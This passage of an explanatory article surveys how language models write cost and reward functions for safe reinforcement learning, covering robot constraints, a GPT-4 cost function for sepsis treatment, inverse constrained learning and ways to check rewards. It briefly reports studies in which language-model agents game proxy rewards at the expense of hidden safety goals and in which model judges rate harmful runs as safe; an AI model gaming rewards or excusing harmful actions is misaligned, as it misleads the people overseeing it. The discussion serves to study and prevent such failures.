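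Even when a constraint function is correct, the robot can violate the constraint if STPR samples too few points from the function. STPR normally samples 1,000 points per constraint. With only 100, the planner routed the robot through gaps between the points in a camera's field of view, and the success rate in that scenario fell from 100 percent to zero.

A constraint on three coordinates is easier to check than most cost functions because a person can plot the whole forbidden region, including places the robot will rarely visit. This is not possible for the navigation task in E2CFD, where the state has 46 numbers. The evidence for STPR is limited to four scenarios, and the prompts already contained the important measurements.

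### Barrier functions

Control engineers often describe safety with a barrier function φ, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, used one to keep a simulated car in its lane on icy roads:

φ(e) = 1 − (e / e_max)²

Here e is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and e_max is the largest distance allowed. The controller estimates the probability that φ will stay non-negative over the next few seconds and limits steering and acceleration to keep that probability high.

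In the main experiments, the language model chose only e_max (3, 5 or 10 metres) and some settings for estimating how slippery the road was. In a further test, models wrote the function φ themselves. The prompt required φ to be at least zero in the centre of the lane and at most zero at e_max on either side. More advanced models produced a higher share of valid functions.

Meeting these conditions does not make a function correct. One of the printed examples of a generated function is

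φ(e) = exp(−|e| / e_max) − 1

The printed formula equals 0 in the centre and about −0.63 at the limit, so it passes. But it is negative everywhere except the exact centre, so a car one centimetre off would count as unsafe. Wang, Deng and colleagues report that all four of their examples produced identical driving, so the printed formula probably contains a mistake. Subtracting 0.37 (1/e) instead of 1 would put the boundary between safe and unsafe at the limit.

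The conditions can also let through a function that is too loose. The prompt offers this one as a working example:

φ(e) = cos(πe / (2e_max))

With e_max at 3 metres, φ correctly turns negative when the car is more than 3 metres from the centre of the lane. But because the cosine repeats, φ is back to 1 at 12 metres, the same value as in the middle of the lane. A car that started 12 metres away would therefore count as perfectly safe. Ordinary driving tests would probably never reveal the error, because a car drifting out of its lane would cross the negative region first.

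### Predicting costs from text

Language models can also turn a written rule into a cost without writing code. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), language models judged violations during training. GPT-3.5 shortened the user's constraint to its essential meaning. A smaller language model then converted the constraint and a text description of what the agent had just done into two lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The cost was 1 if the two lists were similar enough and 0 otherwise. Unlike E2CFD, the system used these costs with a separate budget and a Lagrange multiplier.

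In a grid world with lava, water and grass, the predictions identified 98.0 percent of the violations (recall), and 89.8 percent of the predicted violations were real (precision). In some tasks, the agents broke the rules less often than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues attribute this to false alarms about risky but permitted actions.

False alarms matter more as violations become rarer. Suppose a predictor catches 98 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe states. If one state in ten is a violation, about 92 percent of its alarms are correct. If the agent improves until only one state in a thousand is a violation, about 9 percent are correct, so most penalties fall on safe behaviour.

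This method can accept a new rule in everyday language without anyone writing code, but it needs a text description of every situation. Like using GPT-3 as a judge, it also leaves no code to inspect. Code may be wrong too, but it gives the same answer for the same state, and anyone can test it on states that never came up in training.

### Temporal logic

Some rules depend on the order of events. A car must stop at a red light and wait until it turns green, but a function computed only from the present moment cannot check whether the car stopped. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, G ¬collision means that a collision must never happen.

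Software converts each formula into an automaton, a small program that keeps track of which part of the rule applies. The automaton monitors the agent during each episode and assigns a cost when the agent breaks the rule. These costs have a separate budget. Because the formulas have exact meanings, a computer can verify that an automaton matches its formula, which is much harder with an English sentence.

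It cannot verify that the formula matches the rule its author had in mind. One of the driving examples from Zhang and colleagues is

G(intersection → F green)

The constraint requires that whenever the car enters an intersection, the light must eventually be green. A car that runs a red light therefore satisfies the constraint once the light turns green.

The test results are mixed. In a navigation task, two versions of the method hit walls in 4.3 and 4.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.0 percent for an ordinary constrained agent and 3.7 percent for an agent with no constraints. The test used three seeds, and these differences are within the spread between runs.

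Zhang and colleagues' system starts from finished formulas. A language model could also write the formulas, but Seffo and colleagues point out that logic only connects basic facts, and someone still has to define each fact. A formula can express the rule "never enter the camera's view", but working out which points the camera can see requires code for the geometry.

### Too loose or too strict

A constraint can be wrong in two ways. If it is too loose, it permits something harmful, and if it is too strict, it forbids something harmless. In the invented cup task, the cup spills when it tilts more than 20 degrees. Suppose a cost function charges for tilts above 40 degrees, or above 5:

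| Limit in the cost function | Reward during training | Recorded cost | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 degrees (too loose) | Rises quickly | Near zero | Hurries and spills |
| 20 degrees (correct) | Rises more slowly | Near zero | Delivers without spilling |
| 5 degrees (too strict) | Levels off early | Near zero | Moves very slowly or gives up |

The loose limit produces the best-looking reward curve because the robot can rush and the function does not count the spills. In tests by Xue and colleagues, FISOR alone likewise had a much higher reward than FISOR with PROCO, but it was unsafe on every task.

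With the strict limit, the curve looks like that of a difficult task or an agent that needs more training, and the low cost seems to confirm that the constraint is working. The running robot that lost reward to unnecessary caution would have looked the same. The researchers could detect that loss only because they had also trained the robot without the request for caution.

The recorded cost is near zero in all three cases, so it does not help distinguish them. The problem is worse in E2CFD because the penalty is part of the reward, and a single curve combines the two.

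A better test is to run the cost function on states whose safety is already known, as PROCO does. This shows whether the function is too loose and misses violations, or too strict and flags safe states. The number and variety of examples limit what the test can establish. A function that misses 3 percent of violations still has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 100 violations in a random sample. If the sample contains only collisions with pillars, a perfect score doesn't show whether the function detects collisions with people.

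## What happened when GPT-4 wrote a cost function for sepsis treatment?

GPT-4 included a sensible safety rule that the researchers' cost function lacked, a penalty for raising a drug dose abruptly, but implemented it crudely. Agents trained with GPT-4's function scored slightly higher on average than those trained with the researchers' function. Nearly all of that difference came from one of the four training algorithms, and the score favours policies that give little of the drug.

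*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) proposes a method that learns a cost function from doctors' records. The paper compares this method with alternatives, including a cost function written by GPT-4.

### The task and the two written functions

Severe sepsis can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that tighten the blood vessels. The agent chooses both doses every four hours. It learns from MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive care records.

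Fang and colleagues' hand-written cost function penalizes doses above two thresholds. GPT-4's version also includes a change-rate penalty, which is a cost for changing an action too much between steps. This penalty adds 1 whenever the vasopressor dose rises by more than a set amount. The researchers name both excessive doses and abrupt changes as dangers they want to prevent, but their own function does not penalize abrupt changes.

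There is a good medical case for such a rule, and GPT-4 picked the right drug and a real danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) explains that the body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so a change in dose acts almost at once. A rapid increase can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, and a rapid decrease can make blood pressure collapse. Fluids take hours to clear, so sudden changes in them are less dangerous. A later hazard analysis of the whole treatment process, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), treats a sudden change in vasopressor dose as a major clinical hazard.

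### What the added term charges for

Write aₜ for the vasopressor dose at step t and k for the threshold. The added term is then

c = 1 if aₜ − aₜ₋₁ > k, and 0 otherwise

This is an indicator cost, which is 1 when the agent exceeds the limit, no matter by how much, and 0 otherwise. A graded cost grows with the size of the violation.

Fang and colleagues do not give the value of k, but they count how often doctors changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, so this example uses 0.75. Suppose the doses over four steps are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The rise at the second step adds 1 to the cost. The unchanged dose adds nothing, and neither does stopping the drug at the last step, because the term counts only rises. The total is 1, although the dose changed abruptly twice.

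The table compares GPT-4's form with an indicator that also counts falls and with a graded cost that grows with the amount by which a change in either direction exceeds 0.75.

| Doses over four steps | Rises only (GPT-4's form) | Rises and falls | Graded, rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

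With either indicator, a jump to 1.6 gets the same penalty as a jump to 0.8. An agent that will exceed the threshold anyway has no reason to exceed it by less, and an agent can avoid the penalty while raising the dose by 0.74 at every step. The graded cost removes the first problem, but someone has to choose how much weight to give an excess of 0.85 relative to everything else. Robot controllers often use a graded penalty with no threshold, the squared difference between successive commands. Applied to the first row, it would give a penalty of 0.64 for the rise and 0.64 for the fall. It would also slightly penalize every small adjustment, which is harmless for a motor but may be unwelcome in a treatment that doctors are supposed to adjust in small steps.

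None of these rules depends on the patient's condition. A large increase may be the right treatment for someone whose blood pressure is collapsing, but it carries the same penalty as it would for a stable patient. GPT-4's term may therefore be too strict in an emergency, as well as being too lenient about withdrawal.

All of this follows from the form of the code. Fang and colleagues did not compare agents trained with and without the change term, so we don't know how much the term's rigidity affected the trained policies.

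### A dose the agent cannot see

A cost function usually takes the current state and action as inputs. GPT-4's term also depends on the previous dose, which is not among the measurements listed as part of the patient's state in this study.

The code can still run, because a program working through the hospital records can look up the dose in the row above and calculate the cost. But the agent's policy sees only the patient's measurements, so it has to treat two patients with identical measurements alike, even if one is already on a dose of 0.8 and the other is on none. Giving 0.8 has a cost of 0 for the first patient and 1 for the second. The policy therefore cannot learn to raise the dose gradually, though it can learn to keep doses low for everyone, since low doses never produce a large rise.

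One of the four algorithms in the study, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), is less prone to this problem because it chooses each action based on the sequence of earlier states and actions. For the other three, the simplest fix is to add the previous dose, or the latest change in dose, to the state.

### Could the budget have had any effect?

Depending on the budget, the same function could forbid almost everything or nothing. Doctors changed the vasopressor dose by more than 0.75 in 2.45 percent of steps, which comes to about 0.25 changes in ten steps. If every one of them earned a charge, a budget of 0 or 0.1 per ten steps would rule out the doctors' own practice. (GPT-4's term counts only rises. If half of the changes were falls, the doctors' total would be about 0.12, which is still above both budgets.)

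The published settings go to the other extreme. For two of the algorithms, COptiDICE and BCQ-Lag, Fang and colleagues list a cost limit of 10, a maximum length of ten steps and a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that earned one charge at every single step would have a total cost of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 9.56

This is under the limit, and in practice the change term could not reach even this total. As long as doses stay below 1.5, the dose has to come down after a rise of more than 0.75 before it can rise that much again, so ten steps can include at most five such rises. The limit could only take effect if the function's other terms added penalties in the same steps. For example, two penalties at every step would total about 19.

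The Lagrange multiplier falls to zero when the cost stays under the limit, so an agent trained with BCQ-Lag could have ignored GPT-4's change term.

### The results

Fang and colleagues trained agents with four algorithms that learn from fixed records, using four cost functions with each algorithm. The table shows the agents' scores for the whole action, meaning both drugs together, where higher is better.

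| Algorithm | No cost | Hand-written | GPT-4 | Learned from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.00 | 49.40 | 50.70 | 56.15 |
| COptiDICE | 51.25 | 53.90 | 54.35 | 54.60 |
| BCQ-Lag | 49.35 | 53.69 | 57.88 | 54.49 |
| CDT | 58.90 | 57.80 | 56.35 | 60.00 |
| Average | 52.6 | 53.7 | 54.8 | 56.3 |

GPT-4's cost function beat the hand-written one with three of the four algorithms, but it beat using no cost with only two. The learned cost did best with every algorithm except BCQ-Lag.

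GPT-4's cost function scored about 1.1 points higher on average than the hand-written one, and nearly all of that lead comes from BCQ-Lag. Across the other three algorithms, the averages are 53.7 with no cost function, 53.7 with the hand-written one and 53.8 with GPT-4's, so having a cost function made almost no difference on average.

The BCQ-Lag result is also the hardest to explain. GPT-4's function raised the score by 8.5 points compared with using no cost function, but its change term alone could never reach the listed limit. Perhaps the other terms added enough to reach it, or the multiplier started above zero and affected early training. The gain may also be due to chance. The result is poor evidence that penalising abrupt increases improved the treatment.

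### What the score rewards

As with the medR policies, no patient received any of the recommended treatments. The score compares the doses a policy recommends with the doses doctors gave, and it rises when most of the patients treated most like the policy recommends survived.

However, survivors tend to need less vasopressor, because doctors give large doses to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. A policy that recommends hardly any vasopressor will therefore resemble the treatment survivors received, and can score well even if it couldn't help anyone in septic shock.

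The hand-written cost produced roughly that kind of policy, with vasopressor doses close to zero. If a cost function penalizes only overdosing, a policy can always avoid the penalty by giving no drug. In *Rewards and reprimands*, the University of York's account of a related sepsis project, clinicians avoided this problem by identifying both extreme underdosing and extreme overdosing as dangerous. They also made the rules depend on the patient's condition. For example, giving more fluid to a patient who already has too much is harmful, even when nobody knows the ideal dose.

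The learned cost may have the same weakness. The highest vasopressor dose in its policy was 0.11, whereas Jia and colleagues put the level that doctors usually consider high at 0.5. A policy that never goes above 0.11 can't make a jump of 0.75, so it would look perfectly smooth whatever its cost function said about changes. It also did badly on a plainer measure, the error between recommended and actual vasopressor doses, with 1.13 compared with 0.32 for giving no drug at all. (The figures are hard to reconcile. If doses never exceed 0.11, the error should be at most about 0.43, so the maximum and the error may be on different scales.)

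### A change penalty that researchers did test

Four years earlier, Jia and colleagues had directly tested a penalty on vasopressor changes. A person designed the penalty, but the experiment is the closest available evidence on what such a term can do.

They began with an existing method that learns from MIMIC-III and chooses among five vasopressor levels, represented by doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. For each of 2,160 test patients, they looked for the largest possible jump in a single step, between 0 and 0.786 in either direction. Under the doctors' real decisions, 2.6 percent of patients had one. Under the trained policy it was 35 percent. (These are shares of patients, so they are not comparable with the 2.45 percent of steps in the newer study, which also did not limit itself to this one jump.)

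Jia and colleagues then made two changes. They added the latest change in dose to the patient's state, so that the agent could see it, and they added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

λ₂ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

Taking the absolute value of the change makes falls count as much as rises, which fixes the most obvious fault in GPT-4's version. After retraining, 7.87 percent of patients had a maximal jump, a drop of more than three quarters. The new policy also recommended vasopressors in 24 percent of steps, down from 38 percent, compared with 15 percent for the doctors. Less frequent use probably explains some of the improvement, but jumps fell much more steeply than use did.

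The penalty has a graded formula, but in practice it is an indicator cost, because the agent has only five doses to choose from and only one size of jump triggers a penalty, always of a fixed amount. The jump between 0 and 0.786 exceeds the threshold by 0.036, while the next largest, between 0.04 and 0.786, is 0.746 and falls just short. An agent could therefore avoid the penalty by giving a token dose of 0.04 first. The published plots show smaller changes overall after retraining, so the policy seems not to have relied on this workaround.

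Jia and colleagues introduced the two changes together, so it is also unclear which one was responsible for the result. As printed, the penalty depends on which dose the agent currently rates highest. A slight adjustment to the agent's ratings usually doesn't change which dose that is, so the penalty stays the same and gives the training algorithm little indication of how to improve. Letting the agent see the latest dose change may therefore have mattered more than penalizing it.

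Jia and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy from the records, and the safer policy scored above the doctors but below the original policy. They then plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses. For both policies, mortality was lowest where the doctors had given the recommended dose. The original policy did well on this check even though it made the most extreme jump possible in a third of patients, a problem that was clear from counting the jumps. The check is similar to the score that Fang and colleagues used.

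### Charging for the effect on the patient

A cost function can penalize bad patient outcomes instead of limiting the dose. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated treatment tasks built from clinical data, includes an example of each type, both designed by people.

Their sepsis cost is a count of indicators. It adds 1 if the vasopressor dose reaches a cap, 1 if lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) reaches 4 millimoles per litre, and 1 if blood oxygen saturation drops to 88 percent or below. A lactate of 4.1 adds the same amount as a lactate of 12. Specialists were still writing indicator costs in 2026, so these costs are evidently not peculiar to language models. However, an agent can exceed their budget, which is an average of 0.1 per decision, or one violation in ten decisions.

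For acute hypotension, a sudden and dangerous fall in blood pressure, the benchmark uses a graded cost. One of its four parts charges for blood pressure that the treatment has pushed too high:

min(2, max(0, (pressure − 85) / 10))

The blood pressure is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. This part of the cost is 0 at 85 or below, 0.5 at 90, 1 at 95, and 2 from 105 upwards. The other parts similarly penalise high lactate, low urine output and low blood oxygen. The average total cost must stay at or below 0.8.

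This design partly solves the problem of the patient in an emergency. Under the formula, a large increase in the drug receives no penalty if it brings a collapsing patient's blood pressure up to 75, but a penalty of 1.5 if the patient ends up at 100. The cost function does not directly penalize low pressure after an abrupt withdrawal, but the reward function does, since the reward falls once the pressure leaves the range from 65 to 80.

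A graded cost has a drawback when the budget limits the average cost. Ten excesses of 0.1 use as much of the budget as one excess of 1, so a policy can offset a serious violation by being slightly better elsewhere. The formula builds in this exchange, but whether doctors would accept it is a medical question. The benchmark does not compare graded and indicator costs on the same task, so it doesn't show which trains the better policy.

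Another difficulty is that the benchmark calculates the training cost only when the agent makes a decision, while norepinephrine acts within minutes. A four-hour step like the one in the GPT-4 study could miss an entire dangerous rise and recovery. The same group studied this gap in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), using a simulator of one sepsis patient in which lactate had to stay below 8.5. When the agent's eight decisions were evenly spaced, 0.6 percent of runs were safe. With the same underlying algorithm, all runs were safe when the agent could choose the timing and the constraint included a safety margin for the time between decisions. One simulated patient is a narrow test, but the result suggests that the timing of safety checks can matter as much as the rule being checked.

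### Learning the cost from what doctors did

The method that Fang and colleagues were proposing dispenses with a written cost. It belongs to a field called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers the limits that experts observe from demonstrations of their work. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic loop:

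1. Train a policy to maximise a known reward, at first without any constraint.
2. Compare its behaviour with the experts'. Where the policy does something that the experts avoid, raise the cost.
3. Train the policy again with the new cost, and repeat until it behaves like the experts.

They illustrate the algorithm with an agent looking for the shortest path across a grid. The agent first goes straight to the goal. The expert takes a detour, so the algorithm marks the squares on the direct route as forbidden. The agent then finds another shortcut, the algorithm marks that one as forbidden too, and after a few rounds only the expert's detour is left.

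Nobody can test a different policy on hospital records, so Fang and colleagues trained a model of how patients and treatments develop over time and used it to generate unsafe sequences of decisions for comparison. Their cost function is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It takes in the history of measurements and doses, so it can respond to an abrupt change without anyone adding the previous dose to the state. It also gives extra weight to moments that seem critical.

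A basic weakness of this approach is that different constraints can explain the same behaviour. An expert may avoid an action because it is dangerous or because it was never needed. Liu, Xu and colleagues show three different forbidden regions that explain one path equally well. A common remedy is to choose the smallest set of prohibitions that explains what the expert did. In sepsis treatment, doctors rarely change the vasopressor dose by more than 0.75. An algorithm that relies only on how often doctors make larger changes could classify them as forbidden, when they may be rare because few patients need them.

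The loop also takes the reward function as given. If doctors were pursuing a goal that the reward leaves out, such as sparing a dying patient further treatment, their choices will look as if they followed a constraint, and the learned cost will include that error. The error is hard to find because the cost is a neural network, whereas anyone can see the fault in GPT-4's term by reading the line and asking what happens when the dose falls.

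*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also combines written and learned limits. It uses medical knowledge to write a cost for crossing physiological safety limits, and adds a second constraint, learned from data, that keeps the policy close to situations and treatments found in the records. The written limits cover cases where the doctors' own decisions may have been unsafe, since a cost learned purely by imitation would tend to accept those decisions as normal. On MIMIC-III sepsis data, the method reduced estimated mortality by 78 percent compared with the doctors' decisions. Like the other sepsis results, that figure is an estimate from past records.

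## Which errors can a good score hide?

When the reward function and the score contain the same error, training succeeds and the good score hides the error. In the sepsis study by Jia and colleagues, the original policy scored well despite abrupt dose changes because the score did not measure them. Errors such as reward flooding are easier to find because the agent usually fails at the task.

### A proxy in place of the goal

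A proxy is a quantity that usually rises with the goal and is easier to measure, like the game score in the boat race. In the package-pushing search by Lee and colleagues, the robot soon passed the benchmark's success test every time, but it was leaning on the box, so GPT-4.1 rated how well it followed the instruction at only 0.30 out of 1. Later rounds raised the rating to 0.68, but the success rate could not show this improvement because it was already at its maximum.

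*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models as agents in small grid worlds. The agents see a proxy reward, while the researchers also score a safety objective that the agents cannot see. Leading models earned high rewards without any training on these tasks but did worse on the hidden objective. Training on the visible reward increased that reward, while the hidden score stayed flat or fell. The models did not write the rewards, so the result concerns proxy rewards in general.

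### A variable left out

Leaving a variable out of a reward function has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that earns reward for progress but none for passenger comfort. It may learn to accelerate and brake sharply, and a score based on completed trips would not show this.

An automated search can also remove a variable that the model did include. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors. A reward function that penalises motor force therefore tends to lose to one that doesn't. To counter this, they prompted the model to include terms for safety, such as smooth and stable movement. They preferred this to adding a penalty afterwards, which might outweigh the rest of the reward and make the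 robot too cautious.

The safety instruction changed what the model wrote, but the search still picked the winner by its score in simulation. Tests on real robots provided a check outside simulation. On various real surfaces, the four-legged robot moved 34 percent faster and travelled 20 percent farther than one trained with a human-designed setup. The system also varied the simulator's physics during training, so the safety instruction may account for only part of that gain.

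### A wrong number

Suppose the prompt says a cup spills when tilted 20 degrees, but the real cup spills at 12. If the score uses the same wrong number as the reward function, the robot can carry the cup at 18 degrees, spill the drink, and still get a perfect score. A wrong unit can have the same effect. If someone enters a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour as 30 metres per second, the car may drive at 108 kilometres per hour without any recorded violation.

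The best-documented wrong numbers are the collision penalties in published driving rewards. Knox and colleagues tested them by asking how much risk of a crash each reward function accepts. They compared a car that stays parked with one that completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The two options have equal value when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example where success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. This gives p = 5/6, so driving scores higher than parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long, the reward function accepts a crash every 55 kilometres. Limiting crashes to one per million kilometres would take a penalty of about a million.

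Knox and colleagues could make this calculation for nine published reward functions, one of them for a racing game. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

A test drive may not reveal a badly chosen crash penalty, because a car that can easily avoid crashing will do so whether the penalty is 50 or a million. The size of the penalty matters when safe driving is difficult and the car should refuse to go. Because a huge penalty could teach an inexperienced agent never to move, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small one and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

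### A side effect nobody mentioned

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) studied rewards for allocating a limited resource, such as health workers' attention, in *Balancing Act*. The reward function gives some people more weight than others, and a planning algorithm then decides who gets help. In one experiment, the prompt was "Prioritize agents with low income". An earlier system, in which the language model both wrote the candidate functions and chose among them, picked one that increased the benefit to people with low incomes but reduced the benefit to highly educated people, whom the prompt had not mentioned.

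The shift happened because income and education are related and the total amount of help is fixed. The function would have received a perfect score on a test of whether low-income people benefited.

Verma and colleagues had the language model write candidate reward functions and a separate program choose among them. The program scores each candidate on every stated goal, which can include leaving the distribution across education levels unchanged, and combines the scores by a rule that the user picks. If one candidate scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two goals and another scores 0.5 and 0.4, adding the scores favours the first, while comparing their lowest scores favours the second. This method protects only the groups that somebody thought to list. Reporting how the benefit changed for every recorded characteristic would catch more errors.

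### When one model writes both the reward and the test

In LEARN-Opt, the system by Cardenoso and Caarls, a language model derives the reward functions and the measures that judge them from the same description. E2CFD also uses a generated fitness score. The worry about such systems is that they are circular:

1. The model misunderstands the task, or the description contains a false statement.
2. The same mistake enters both the reward function and the measure.
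3. Training produces a policy that earns a high reward, and the measure rates it highly.
4. The reward and the measure agree, so nobody has a reason to look further.

Step 2 does not always happen, because a model may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently on two occasions, and a test for success is often much simpler to write than a reward that an agent can learn from. Suppose a model misunderstands one task in ten. If its mistakes in the reward and the measure were unrelated, both would be wrong in about one task in a hundred. If the measure repeated 60 percent of the reward's mistakes, six tasks in a hundred would end with a wrong reward and a good score. Voting among several generated measures reduces random mistakes but does not correct a false statement in the description they all came from.

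A measure written by someone other than the model avoids the model's misunderstanding, but it can still be a poor proxy. For example, people wrote the success test for the package task, and it counted a thrown package as a success. To catch an error, a measure also has to record something the reward function may have missed.

In the Gran Turismo study by Ma and colleagues, some agents were gaining places through illegal shortcuts. The researchers therefore recorded how long each car spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track, as well as its finishing position. They based limits on the worst values among five GT Sophy agents and counted any agent that exceeded a limit as finishing last.

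When a researcher commented on the best agent after each round, all ten searches produced an agent that stayed within the limits for fair driving. When a language model wrote the comments, only three searches did, although one of the ten produced an agent that beat GT Sophy's average placing.

### Does a second model count as independent?

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to choose between agents whose rewards GPT-4o had written. To test how well it judged, they asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of drives. GPT-4.1's choices matched theirs 74 percent of the time, while the people agreed with each other 79 percent of the time. When GPT-4.1 was given only video, without driving data, its agreement with the people fell to 63 percent.

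That makes GPT-4.1 nearly as good as another person at picking the better of two drives. But the same judge also chose the agents in the searches without human comments, and most of those agents broke the limits. Average agreement does not measure how often the judge accepts the particular mistakes the reward-writing model makes.

*OpenAgentSafety* (2025), which tests language models that carry out computer tasks, compares a model judge with a program that inspects the result. The two rarely disagreed, but when they did, the judge had usually rated a run as safe even though the program had found a harmful change, such as a leaked document. The program is a useful independent check because it looks at where the document went and doesn't have to interpret the agent's actions.

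*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) suggests checking generated rewards with either a second language model or a formal verifier, which is software that proves properties of code. It says safety-critical uses need stronger guarantees than a language model can give. A verifier could prove, for example, that a function never rewards entering a zone that a person has marked as forbidden. A second model can't provide such a proof, and it may have learned the same mistaken assumptions from similar training text. Users can estimate this risk by showing the second model behaviour they know to be wrong and counting how often it approves.

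### Two rewards with the same success rate

Other measures examine the reward function directly instead of the policy it trains. In this invented example, the cup robot meets a person in the kitchen, and the table shows the total reward for three possible trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions):

| What the robot does | Cup delivered? | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives around the person | Yes | 10 | 10 |
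| Waits and never delivers | No | 0 | 0 |
| Knocks the person over | Yes | −20 | 6 |

If there is room to drive around the person, a robot trained with either reward A or reward B does so and succeeds every time. If the person blocks the only route, the robot trained with A waits, but the robot trained with B knocks the person over.

A simple check, correlating total reward with success across a set of episodes, gives the wrong answer here. If the three trajectories are equally common, the correlation with delivery is 0.92 for B and −0.19 for A, because the success test also ignores the collision.

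### Distances between reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to argue against judging a reward only by the policy it trains. It proposes EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy.

EPIC first removes the effect of potential-based shaping. It takes the reward for each move from one state to another, subtracts the average reward for moves out of the first state, and adds the discounted average for moves out of the second. A constant centres the result. Any potential-based bonus cancels out. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a sample of moves and converts it to a distance:

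D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), it ignores changes of scale and constant shifts, which don't change the best policy.

Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for crossing a small grid beside a cliff. If the agent always moves as intended, both rewards have the same best policy, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. On a slippery floor the best policies differ, because one reward penalizes falling heavily enough to make a detour worthwhile.

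The result depends on which moves are sampled. In the kitchen example, the correlation between the total rewards under A and B is 0.22 if all three trajectories are equally common, but 0.88 in a sample of 60 careful deliveries, 39 waits and one collision. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one remote state, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on moves from a random policy, yet agents trained on it did very badly. The distance rose to 0.397 when measured on a mixture of random and expert moves.

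*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on moves unlike any in its training data, where its values are unreliable. This matters less for rewards written as code, although the sample can still include physically impossible moves. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound: a small distance between two rewards does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

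The biggest practical obstacle to using EPIC is that it needs a trusted reward for comparison, which a user in a new field does not have. An expert's reward is an imperfect substitute. In the Gran Turismo study, how closely a generated reward matched GT Sophy's had almost no relationship to how well the agent trained on it placed (a correlation of −0.18).

### Agreement with human rankings

People often find it easier to say which of two trajectories is better than to give either a number. Ma and colleagues filtered candidate rewards by their agreement with such judgements. Without ties, the score they used, the trajectory alignment coefficient, is

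(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the reward function ranks as the person did and Q is the number it ranks the other way. Most people would rank driving around first, waiting second and knocking someone over last. Reward A agrees on all three pairs and scores 1. Reward B gets one pair wrong and scores 0.33. Calculating this takes no training run and no trusted reward.

A reward function can have a fairly high coefficient and still make a serious error. Muslimani and colleagues add a fourth option to their driving example, a 90 percent chance of success with a 10 percent chance of a crash. This option's expected reward is 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably rather stay parked. The function ranks the other five pairs correctly and scores 0.67. The coefficient counts every pair equally, however serious the error, so users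 should also check which pairs the function ranks wrongly.

In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, seeing the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient raised the share who picked the better of two rewards from 65 to 93 percent. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 people the harder task of setting eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The resulting agents landed on the pad 63 percent of the time when the designers saw the coefficient and 20 percent when they didn't. Only five people worked without it, and the reported spread suggests that one of them wrote a reward that nearly always worked while the other four wrote rewards that failed.

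The number of judgements needed depends on the task. In the 2025 study's small grid world, a ranking of 12 trajectories, or 66 pairs, gave nearly the same coefficients as a ranking of 1,200. In Gran Turismo, the coefficient predicted clearly better than guessing only with about 100 comparisons, but each search collected at most 40. Variety also matters, because rewards A and B would both score 1 on a set without collisions. If a language model supplies the rankings, as in Gran Turismo, the circularity can return.

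### Sanity checks on driving rewards

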